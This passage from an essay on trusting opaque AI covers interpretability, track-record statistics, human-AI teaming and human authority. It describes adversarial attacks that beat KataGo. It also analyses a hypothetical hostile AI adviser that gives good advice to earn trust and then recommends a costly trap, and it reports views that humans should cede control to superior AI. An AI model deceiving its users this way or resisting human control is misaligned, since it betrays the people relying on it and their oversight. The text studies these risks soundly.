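A second test is useful only if its data played no part in choosing what to test. If a company tries 20 useless programs on the same supposedly new data, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass by luck. New data can also repeat an old flaw. The image classifier that relied on how long files took to open would have done just as well on new pictures from the same databases. Smith's random numbers therefore show why testing is needed, but an argument for understanding has to be based on mistakes that testing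 misses.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that important decisions, such as those made in courts and hospitals, call for interpretable models, which people can follow from input to prediction. She objects to the common practice of using an opaque model and adding a second program to explain it. If the second program always gave the same answer as the first, users would not need the first. If it agrees 90 percent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and users do not know which.

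Even perfect agreement would not be enough, because the second program might reach the same predictions in a different way. In the American data that Rudin has studied, age and criminal history are correlated with race. An explaining program could therefore give race as the reason a black defendant is likely to be rearrested, even though the original program never used race. QUEEN's explanations are hard to rely on for the same reason, because a justification can differ from the actual cause.

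Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin reports that it is no more accurate than three if-then rules that a computer derived from data, using little more than a person's age and number of past crimes. A judge reading those rules would see that they leave out how serious the current charge is. COMPAS leaves this out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know that, so they may wrongly assume the score already includes it.

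The long form is also more likely to contain errors. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 2 percent of forms with two entries. A test on cleaned records would not reveal this problem.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, though many people accept opaque systems because they expect them to be more accurate. When the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. The team improved its predictions more by using the results to find and correct faults in the data.

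Rudin's claim is convincing for tables of this kind but less so elsewhere. In chess, interpretability did conflict with strength, since Stockfish became stronger when a neural network replaced its handwritten evaluation function. Rudin accepts that neural networks have brought large gains with images, though she thinks researchers can make those networks partly interpretable without losing accuracy. She also allows that some important decisions might require an opaque system, but says she has never come across such a decision. The language models of 2026 are a harder case than any she considered, because no readable model can do most of what they do.

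Some of the failures that critics blame on opacity come from a lack of testing. Rudin mentions pollution models that rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) describes how Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a company's secret model during the California wildfires of 2018. Anyone could have checked such a model against air monitors on the ground without knowing how it worked.

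### Medicines that nobody could explain

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, replied in 2019 to people who wanted doctors to avoid opaque systems by pointing out that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to use both drugs because patients got better.

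London also argued that relying on plausible explanations has harmed patients. Surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, believing this would stop the disease from returning, until clinical trials proved them wrong. Researchers stopped another trial early, in which people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, because those taking the supplements were getting more cancer and dying more often. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, though researchers usually have a theory of why each should work.

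These cases show that an explanation is poor evidence for a treatment when people know little about its causes. Reading a model can still be useful, because a reader may notice a mistake even without a complete theory. In an example London discusses, researchers trained a neural network on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as safer than average because they died less often. They did so because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care.

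Suppose 5 percent of these asthma patients die with intensive care and 20 percent would die without it. The network's estimate of 5 percent will match the records, no matter how many anyone checks. If a hospital then uses the estimate to decide who can go home, 20 percent of the asthma patients it sends home will die.

London answers that the network correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and that the hospital would be wrong to use it for a different question. He wants regulators to limit each system to tasks on which it has passed tests, including trials that compare it with existing care. Such a trial would expose a mistake that a test on old records cannot, but only after some patients had come to harm. Understanding the program could prevent that harm, because a doctor who saw that it treated asthma as a good sign would object before the trial began.

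London's argument is stronger when he compares opaque programs with doctors. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an unusual patient relies on experience that other people cannot inspect, and may be unable to explain the decision. If a program makes fewer mistakes than the doctor on the same cases, choosing the doctor because doctors can give reasons may lead to avoidable deaths.

### Reasons to believe and reasons to act

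Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn this approach into a general theory called computational reliabilism. If a program for calculating chemotherapy doses has been reliable, they argue, doctors are justified in believing its next answer. They list four kinds of evidence for reliability:

- comparisons of the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data
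- checks that its results do not depend on arbitrary features of the model
- its successes and failures in earlier use
- the judgement of experts in the field

They also argue that transparency only changes what has to be trusted. If a second program displays the reasons for the first one's answer, a doctor has to trust that the display is accurate, and the second program may be just as opaque. Rudin would agree, since she makes a similar complaint about added explanations. But the argument does not apply to her three rules for predicting arrests, because those rules are the whole model and there is no second program to trust.

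Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about transparency. They say reliabilism does not require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for showing that an opaque program is reliable. Their argument works better if transparency is one more kind of evidence of reliability, useful when available.

They also compare opaque programs to MRI scanners, which doctors use responsibly without fully understanding them. But engineers and physicists do understand the scanners and can work out when the images will be misleading. A hospital that buys an opaque network may have no such experts to consult.

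They argue that reliability justifies believing a result but not acting on it. They imagine a program that correctly detects a raised risk of a dangerous blood infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups can accept the program's estimate and say that they are putting safety first. More testing might make the estimate more precise, but people would still have to weigh the harm of the side effects against the harm of an untreated infection.

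In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, beginning with this gap between belief and action. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that several critics doubted whether reliabilism could be an alternative to transparency. The answer depends largely on how much a good record can prove.

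### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. After 300 tests without a failure, the bound is 1 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests cannot show that. One failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

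| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean tests needed | Time needed at 100 tests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 82 years |

A program that sorts photographs can easily meet the first standard. A system whose failures could kill thousands of people might have to meet the last, and after any change to the system, its old tests might no longer count. The number of future uses also matters. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, so if hospitals use the system on a million patients, the tests do not rule out 1,000 failures.

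The formula also assumes that testers can recognise a failure, which is often impossible in bail decisions, and that the cases are independent. A thousand scans from one machine may all share the same quirk, so they would provide much less evidence than a thousand independent tests.

Most importantly, future cases have to resemble the tested ones. Durán and Jongsma mention that IBM's cancer program Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at a New York hospital and one in Copenhagen. The differences between those hospitals arose by accident, but a record can become worthless much faster when an opponent can deliberately choose cases unlike the tested ones.

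### The rings that beat KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned mostly by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Amateurs and professionals began using it in 2019 to practise and to analyse their games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo.

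This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could not see the numbers inside KataGo's network, but it could get the network's output for any position and use it in its search. At first it found a trick that made KataGo pass too early and lose on a technicality of the scoring rules. After the researchers blocked that trick, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new attacker against the corrected version.

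The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The attacker won 97 percent of its games when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move (a visit is one trip down the search tree). The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. The attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo made 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

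The attacker played Go so poorly that amateurs could beat it. A Go expert among the researchers learned the trick from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

Other programs had the same weakness. People have used the ring trick to beat ELF OpenGo, which had earlier won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Even against players of that kind, 20 wins are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14 percent, and they set no limit on how often it would lose to someone using the trick.

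KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08 percent at first, from positions with rings. Tests of the changed program show how a good result can mislead. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023, which put the upper bound on its win rate at about 6 percent. After the researchers trained the attacker further, it won 47 percent of 400 games against the same network, even though KataGo was now searching much more deeply.

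*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, the type of network that language models use. The table gives the results of ring attacks on each defence, using a new or retrained attacker each time.

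| Program | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo of May 2023, practised on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo of December 2023, with more such practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with still more | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

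The defences did help. Another attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power spent on the nine-round version, beat that version in 81 percent of games at 512 visits but in only 4 percent at 4,096. Each defence also worked well against the attacks it was prepared for. None of them stopped new variations, although Tseng and colleagues say that people find the variations about equally easy to handle. One attacker found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and a rule against repeating positions prevents it from recovering.

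KataGo has become stronger since then. Its update log announces a very strong new network in April 2026, but no entry reports a fix for the ring problem. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, describes a newer transformer version that misreads complicated fights less often. The 2024 results do not show how well these networks would resist an attack, and neither do their higher ratings, since those come largely from games against other versions of KataGo, which do not try to exploit the weakness.

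In July 2026 the world's top Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and had five hours for each game. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not think during Shin's turns. In the second game Shin reduced the open space early, protected his lead and won by 4.5 points. His win showed how strong a person can be on favourable terms, whereas the ring attacks exposed a mistake that a beginner could learn to avoid.

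### What understanding added

KataGo's failures count against trusting a record of ordinary games, but they don't clearly show that trust needs understanding. Knowing how KataGo was trained had not prevented the weakness, and Wang and colleagues showed how serious it was by attacking the program, which is a kind of test. Durán and Jongsma could fairly say that a proper record should include determined attempts to make a system fail.

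Such attempts have the same limit as other tests, since passing one shows little about the next. Understanding how KataGo was trained helped to explain why. In a comment on *Beyond the board*, KataGo's developer wrote that rings are rare in self-play, so the network gets too little practice to learn how to handle them. Rings also differ in size, in the space they enclose and in the state of the groups around them, so the number of combinations is enormous. According to an estimate in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, such positions made up much less than tenths of a percent of practice games before the extra training.

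This explanation gives a reason to expect that fixing the weakness to one kind of ring will leave weaknesses to others, as Tseng and colleagues found. It also suggests looking for other weaknesses in positions that matter but seldom arise when the program plays itself. The developer found a similar cause for the two-stone weakness. The rule against repetition almost never affects the right move, and changing it did not change the network's predictions in the positions where the rule did matter. Neither discovery required tracing a whole decision through the network, so partial knowledge of what a system has had the chance to learn can be enough to show where its record stops being a reliable guide.

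### Decisions with and without a usable record

A tested record can be enough to trust a system when it handles many similar cases, its mistakes soon come to light, and the acceptable failure rate is high enough to measure by testing. It also helps if nobody gains by looking for its weak spots. Few important decisions meet all these conditions, but some come close.

| Decision | How far a record can go | What understanding has to add |
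|---|---|---|
| Whether a scan shows a known disease | Far, if tests use patients and machines like those at the hospital, and continue after it starts using the system | Little, apart from checking for giveaways such as a label on the image |
| Whether a pneumonia patient can go home | Old records can mislead, because the decision changes the care the patient receives | Which facts lower the predicted risk, and why |
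| Whether to release a defendant | Part of the way, since nobody sees what jailed defendants would have done | What the score leaves out, and whether its data are correct |
| Which tax returns to inspect | Only until dishonest taxpayers adapt | Which features the system relies on and how easily people could fake them |
| Whether to launch a nuclear strike | Almost nowhere | Nearly everything |

For the scan, a well-tested opaque program is a better choice than a readable one that misses more tumours. For bail, Rudin's argument is hard to answer, because a readable model seems to be just as accurate and lets a judge see what it leaves out. If the tax office uses a program its inspectors can read, dishonest taxpayers can exploit it more easily if the rules leak. But secrecy gives limited protection, since the Go expert beat programs without being shown their internal numbers. The office would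 do better to let its inspectors read the program and pay outsiders to try to cheat it.

Where people know a subject well enough, understanding can take the place of a long record. Engineers trust a new bridge design without testing many copies of it because they can calculate the loads, using theories that many other structures have confirmed. London used structural engineering as his example of a field in which experts can explain their decisions, and contrasted it with medicine.

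Being able to read a program for nuclear war would not be enough reason to trust it. Generals could follow every rule in it, including a rule for predicting how an enemy would respond to a limited strike. But they have never seen such a war, so they could not tell whether the prediction was right. People can see what an interpretable program assumes, but they can correct a false assumption only if they know enough to recognize it.

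## What happens when people take a machine's advice

Courts and hospitals seldom let a program make a decision alone. The program gives a score or a recommendation, and a judge or doctor decides what to do with it, so the result depends on both. Over-reliance means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Changing how much people trust the machine's advice in general reduces one of these mistakes but increases the other. Letting people choose whether to follow the advice helps only if they can tell good advice from bad.

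Suppose a program answers yes-or-no questions and is right in a fraction a of cases. Its user rejects a fraction r of its right answers and a fraction w of its wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the right one, so together they are right in

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

of cases. This beats the program alone only if (1 − a)w is greater than ar. If the program is right 80 percent of the time and the user rejects 5 percent of its right answers, the user has to catch more than 20 percent of its mistakes to be of any help. If the program is right 95 percent of the time, the same user has to catch more than 95 percent of them. At 99 percent, even catching every mistake would not make up for the good advice thrown away. A person who helps a mediocre machine can therefore harm a better one without changing anything about how they use it.

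### Amateurs with three computers

In freestyle chess, players may consult engines, databases and other people during the game. In June 2005 two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online freestyle tournament. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398. In the final they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague rated above 2600 by 2.5 points to 1.5. Without computers, a player rated 1685 could expect about half a point from 100 games against someone rated 2600.

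Dobrov's team had computers too, so the result suggests that the amateurs used their engines better, not that an amateur with an engine beats a grandmaster without one. The amateurs explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from experience or because the engines agreed on them, then divided the lines between them and compared different engines' evaluations of each. They had prepared their openings thoroughly, and one of them had tested the opening of the decisive game in hundreds of games between engines. They also knew which kinds of position each engine tended to misjudge. At one point in that game nearly every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first, but they moved their queen instead, because they saw it would force Dobrov to put his own queen on a worse square.

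The two men did not need to trace an engine's calculations to do this. They had learned from long use where each program went wrong, and they looked harder wherever the programs disagreed. But four games is a small sample, and by their own account they probably had a losing position in one game of an earlier match.

*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players' results in ordinary chess, in chess with engines as advisers, and in tournaments where people choose and tune engines that then play alone. Skill at ordinary chess stopped predicting success once engines were involved. The engines did not explain who won either, since anyone could get a good one. The lasting differences came from skill at working with engines, which was unrelated or even negatively related to skill at ordinary chess.

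Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer* suggests that this happens because grandmasters are confident enough to interfere too often, whereas the best freestyle players overrule the machine only a handful of times a game. Selection could also explain part of the pattern, because a weak player who enters such tournaments is probably unusually good with computers.

### Does a human partner still help?

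Engines have become much stronger since 2005, and the effect is clearest in correspondence chess, where players can take days over a move and the rules allow engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes the change in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). He used to win by finding what engines missed. In one game, a published analysis and the engines of the time favoured castling, which kept an extra pawn but led to an endgame that the defender could block completely. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a winning endgame, though the win was too far ahead for the engines to calculate.

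Such chances have nearly disappeared. Edwards won the title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. According to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025), 126 of the 136 games in the next final were draws, and the other ten were wins only because one player, a former champion, had died. The ten opponents who received those wins share the title.

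The draws are weaker evidence than they seem that people now add nothing. Engines playing alone draw so often that the organisers of the main engine championship start games from unbalanced positions, according to a chess column in The Spectator. If good play by both sides leads to a draw, even a useful human partner would almost never change the result. A better test would start from unbalanced positions and match an engine with a human partner against the same engine alone, on equal hardware.

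A simulation suggests that humanlike moves may still improve a strong engine's play. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, paired Leela with Maia, an engine that imitates human players. Leela is far stronger, but the pair had a high potential to outperform either engine alone if something could recognise when Maia's move was better. Shoresh trained a network to do this without giving it any chess expertise, and it did better than a chess expert. So even if humanlike moves can help an engine, a person may not be the best judge of when to play them.

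### Experts against formulas

Psychologists were comparing people with much simpler machines long before 1997. In 1954 Paul Meehl collected twenty comparisons between expert judgement and statistical formulas, on questions such as who would succeed academically or violate parole. The formulas were at least as accurate as the experts in all but one.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the much larger body of research that followed, on human health and behaviour. In the paper, a prediction is mechanical if a fixed formula or statistical rule combines the information, and clinical if a person does. Mechanical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and substantially worse in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two did about equally well.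 Mechanical predictions kept their advantage even when the experts were more experienced. Experts did relatively worse when they had information from interviews, which many people would expect to be their advantage.

These studies compared experts with formulas, so they do not show how well experts do when they can use a formula's advice. Meehl saw a reason to keep the expert involved. In his example, a formula gives someone a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but the expert then learns that this person is in hospital with a broken leg. The formula does not account for broken legs, so the expert should overrule it.

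People see broken legs more often than they occur. Imagine 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, of which a formula gets 800 right. In ten of the cases it gets wrong, the expert knows of a broken leg, a decisive fact that the formula lacks. If the expert overrules only those ten, the total rises to 810. If the expert also overrules 90 ordinary cases on a hunch no better than chance, 18 wrong answers become right but 72 right answers become wrong. The total falls to 756, even though the expert was right about all ten broken legs.

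People may also reject an algorithm's advice altogether. Behavioral Scientist describes an experiment in which Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to predict how well business students would do. The participants had seen an algorithm beat them on practice questions and could have earned more money by using its answers, but they generally did not use them. The researchers suggested that the participants were more struck by the algorithm's occasional silly mistakes than by their own more frequent ones.

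### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 to test whether a person with AI does better than either alone. It measured each difference as g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), so the average person with help would score above about 74 percent of those without it. But people with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

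When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice. They illustrate this with an experiment that kept the design and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks. The last column below shows what people could have scored by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's, assuming the two made unrelated mistakes.

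| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI | Best possible choice between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

The people judging reviews did barely better than chance, so they had little basis for overruling the AI and would have done better to accept all its answers. The bird watchers came close to the best possible score because they could often see for themselves that the AI was wrong.

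The method slightly exaggerates the losses because it uses the better of two measured scores as the baseline, and the better score tends to be the luckier one too. That bias is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one found when the AI was stronger.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. They found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether people improve on what the AI does by itself.

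AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The overall pattern is more credible because the 2024 analysis found it too, in almost entirely different studies. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although other differences between the experiments could explain this.

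### Do explanations help, or only persuade?

Showing people a machine's reasons might help them tell good advice from bad, but the evidence is mixed. The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. The 2026 analysis found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations. The researchers call that result exploratory, because experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways.

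Even if the explanations caused the gains, they may not have improved anyone's judgement. When a machine is better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often, including a confident tone, will raise their scores. For example, if an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, a person who always follows its advice will also get 80 right, without having to judge any of the answers.

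| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 66 |
| An explanation that only persuades | 68 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 72 |
| An explanation that exposes mistakes | 68 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 84 |
| Always following the AI | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |

If researchers compared only total scores, the persuasive explanation would look like a success, even though it made people worse at catching mistakes and they scored lower than someone who followed every answer. Researchers therefore need to report separately what people did when the advice was wrong. QUEEN's fluent explanations of its chess moves, which may not describe what produced the moves, would need the same test.

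In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of them, and participants were told that it was usually but not always right. Everyone could question the model freely, but half of the participants first read its arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave them no overall advantage. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, a gain of ten percentage points on the questions it got wrong would be cancelled by a loss of just over three points on the rest.

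In a second experiment, people read long answers from GPT-4 and then checked them online. Some also had the model's guidance on how to do the research. After checking, both groups became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. A judge who reads a plausible reason for a risk score could become overconfident in the same way.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people and a chatbot together had outscored either alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly, perhaps because harder questions led to longer conversations. The researchers point out that people could have achieved some of the original success simply by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the chatbot's. This strategy requires no understanding of the chatbot, but people must know some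 answers that the chatbot gets wrong and recognise when they know them, which becomes harder as models get more answers right.

Whether people have evidence of their own also explains most of the cases above. The bird watchers, the forecaster who knows about the broken leg, and a doctor who knows why asthma patients seem to survive pneumonia so well can all check the machine's answer against what they know. An explanation helps them because it shows where their evidence conflicts with the machine's. Someone without such evidence can judge only whether the explanation sounds right, and would usually do better to defer to a machine with a good record on similar cases.

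### An adviser that may want you to lose

Deferring to a stronger adviser makes sense only if it is trying to help. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) imagine a chess player advised by a far stronger machine. The adviser may aim to help the player, or to make the player lose by giving bad advice that looks good. The player knows how likely each possibility is but not which kind of adviser they have. They propose using machine learning to create both kinds of adviser, so that people can practise dealing with an AI more capable than themselves before much depends on it.

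A simpler game shows that a player should sometimes follow an adviser who is probably hostile. One of N doors hides a prize, the player may open one door, and only the adviser knows where the prize is. A friendly adviser names the right door, and a hostile one names an empty door. If p is the chance that the adviser is friendly, following the advice wins with probability p, while a random guess wins with probability 1/N. The player should follow the advice if p is greater than 1/N. With ten doors and a 20 percent chance that the adviser is friendly, following the advice doubles the chance of winning from 10 to 20 percent.

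Choosing the named door is the better bet even though the adviser is hostile four times out of five. The named door wins 20 percent of the time. The prize is behind one of the other nine doors with probability 0.8, so each of those wins only 8.9 percent of the time. In general, if there are N doors and the named one wins with probability p, choosing one of the others wins with probability (1 − p)/(N − 1), which is less than p exactly when p is greater than 1/N.

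The less a chess player has to lose in a position, the less sure the player needs to be that an adviser is friendly before following its advice. Suppose a player would win 95 percent of the time by following a friendly adviser and 5 percent of the time by following a hostile one. A player who would win 60 percent of the time unaided should follow the advice only if the chance that the adviser is friendly is above 61 percent. For a player in a nearly hopeless position, who would win 10 percent of the time unaided, a chance above 6 percent is enough. A patient with no other treatment left has a similar reason to accept advice that a healthier patient should refuse.

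A player who receives advice more than once can also learn from how the earlier advice turned out. In another of the paper's games, the player opens two doors and gets advice before each. One door hides a great prize, worth say 100, another hides a small prize, worth 10, and the rest hide nothing. A friendly adviser points to the great prize first. A hostile one would never give away 100 just to make the player miss 10, so a player who finds the great prize can trust the next piece of advice. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, because the player can tell the two kinds of adviser apart by how they behave.

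Now suppose there is also a trap that takes 1,000 from the player, but only if it is behind the second door opened. A hostile adviser will give away 100 to win the player's trust and then recommend the door with the trap. Good advice at the start no longer shows which kind of adviser the player has, since both kinds would give it. This weakness in track records differs from the one that defeated KataGo, where an opponent found the cases in which the program failed. Here the adviser chooses when to fail, and it will choose the case that matters most. A good record shows that an adviser is competent, but it shows that the adviser is friendly only if a hostile one would have lost more by building the same record than it could gain later.

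Miller and colleagues ask whether players should follow only advice they can understand. This rule would protect players from a hostile adviser's bad move if they can see the flaw, but not if the move looks sound and fails several moves later, further ahead than they can see. It would also make them reject many of a friendly adviser's best moves, since perfect play sometimes looks bizarre to people. Players who follow the rule become safer mainly by giving up some of the stronger machine's help.

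Some experiments on language models have used a similar set-up, in which an adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. With two possible answers, always following the advice is no better than guessing, so judges can benefit only by noticing which arguments are bad. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khan and others in which stronger advisers made this harder, persuading judges more often and so making them less accurate.

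People have also tried the chess version, though with human advisers. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, proposed such an experiment, and members of the forum LessWrong played two games. In each, a player faced a chess program with advice from three stronger players, one honest and two secretly trying to make the player lose. The player in the first game won, but afterwards thought one of the liars was probably the honest adviser. The liars had given mostly good advice early on to gain trust, and the honest adviser had recommended at least one mistake.

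The gap in skill was wider in the second game, where the player was a beginner and the advisers were rated about 1900. Short of time, the beginner captured a rook and left his queen to be taken, although the honest adviser had called the move a terrible blunder. He said afterwards that he had been sure the adviser who told him to take the rook was lying. Two games are far too few to show how often people can resist deception, and no adviser was anywhere near as strong as the machine in the thought experiment.

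## Whether some decisions should stay with people however good the machine

Suppose a machine decides better than any person, long testing has shown this, and nobody has reason to suspect it of giving bad advice on purpose. Even then, the popular argument that Gary Smith attacked shows that the machine should be in charge only with the added premise that whoever decides best should decide.

The premise is much older than computers. Plato used it in the *Republic* to argue that philosophers should rule, just as a ship does better under someone who understands navigation than under whoever wins the crew's favour. The Axios reporter Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, writes that some people in the AI industry hold a version of it. They think that when a machine has proved better than people at jobs such as curing diseases and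 averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control.

The best decision-maker should not always make the decision, and chess itself is a counterexample. A phone can choose better moves than the world champion, but a player who let it do so would no longer be playing. Most people would also refuse to let a program choose whom they marry, even if the couples it matched stayed together longer. Nor does knowing best by itself justify power over other people. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund calls the inference that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". For example, a doctor may be right that a patient should stop smoking but still has no authority to take away the patient's cigarettes.

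A more careful version is that whoever decides best should decide, unless there is a good enough reason against it. This is hard to deny, and it means that anyone who wants to keep a decision for people when a machine would decide better has to give the reason and accept that some decisions will be worse.

### Weizenbaum's book and McCarthy's reply

In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it, and that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby hoped such programs could treat patients. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that computers ought not to do some things even if they can.

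*Judging Computation* reproduces the central passage. Weizenbaum accepts that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these may even be correct. He objects that they will always reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer's knowledge comes from experience quite unlike a human life.
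2. So its intelligence will always be alien to some human affairs.
3. People should not accept judgements about those affairs that rest on alien grounds, even when the judgements are correct.
4. So nobody should give such judgements to computers.

Weizenbaum also distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is calculation, which a programmer can write down, while choosing takes judgement, and he thought the capacity to choose was what makes someone human. In the earlier example of two cancer treatments, the patient has to choose how much a month in poor health is worth. After that, finding the better treatment is arithmetic.

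A machine's prediction of a patient's choice, perhaps based on answers to a questionnaire, does not have the same standing as the choice itself, even if the machine is nearly always right. If an opinion poll could forecast every election perfectly, a country could stop voting and appoint the predicted winners. It would get the same governments, at least at first, but its citizens would no longer be choosing them.

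John McCarthy, who later compared computer chess to racing fruit flies, reviewed Weizenbaum's book for Physics Today (1977). He complained that Weizenbaum called certain experiments and applications immoral because they were "obscene", not because they were dangerous or would not work. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), part of an exchange over a draft of the review, McCarthy asked for a definition of obscenity and wondered how a poor graduate student could be sure of avoiding it. The objection is fair, because if nobody can say what a prohibition covers, its meaning will depend on whoever enforces it.

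The physicist Daniel Greenberger (1977), in *Book-review complaint*, objected to the choice of McCarthy as reviewer because the book severely criticised McCarthy's own work. He called it letting "the wolf tend the sheep". He had a point about fairness, but McCarthy's personal stake does not weaken his arguments.

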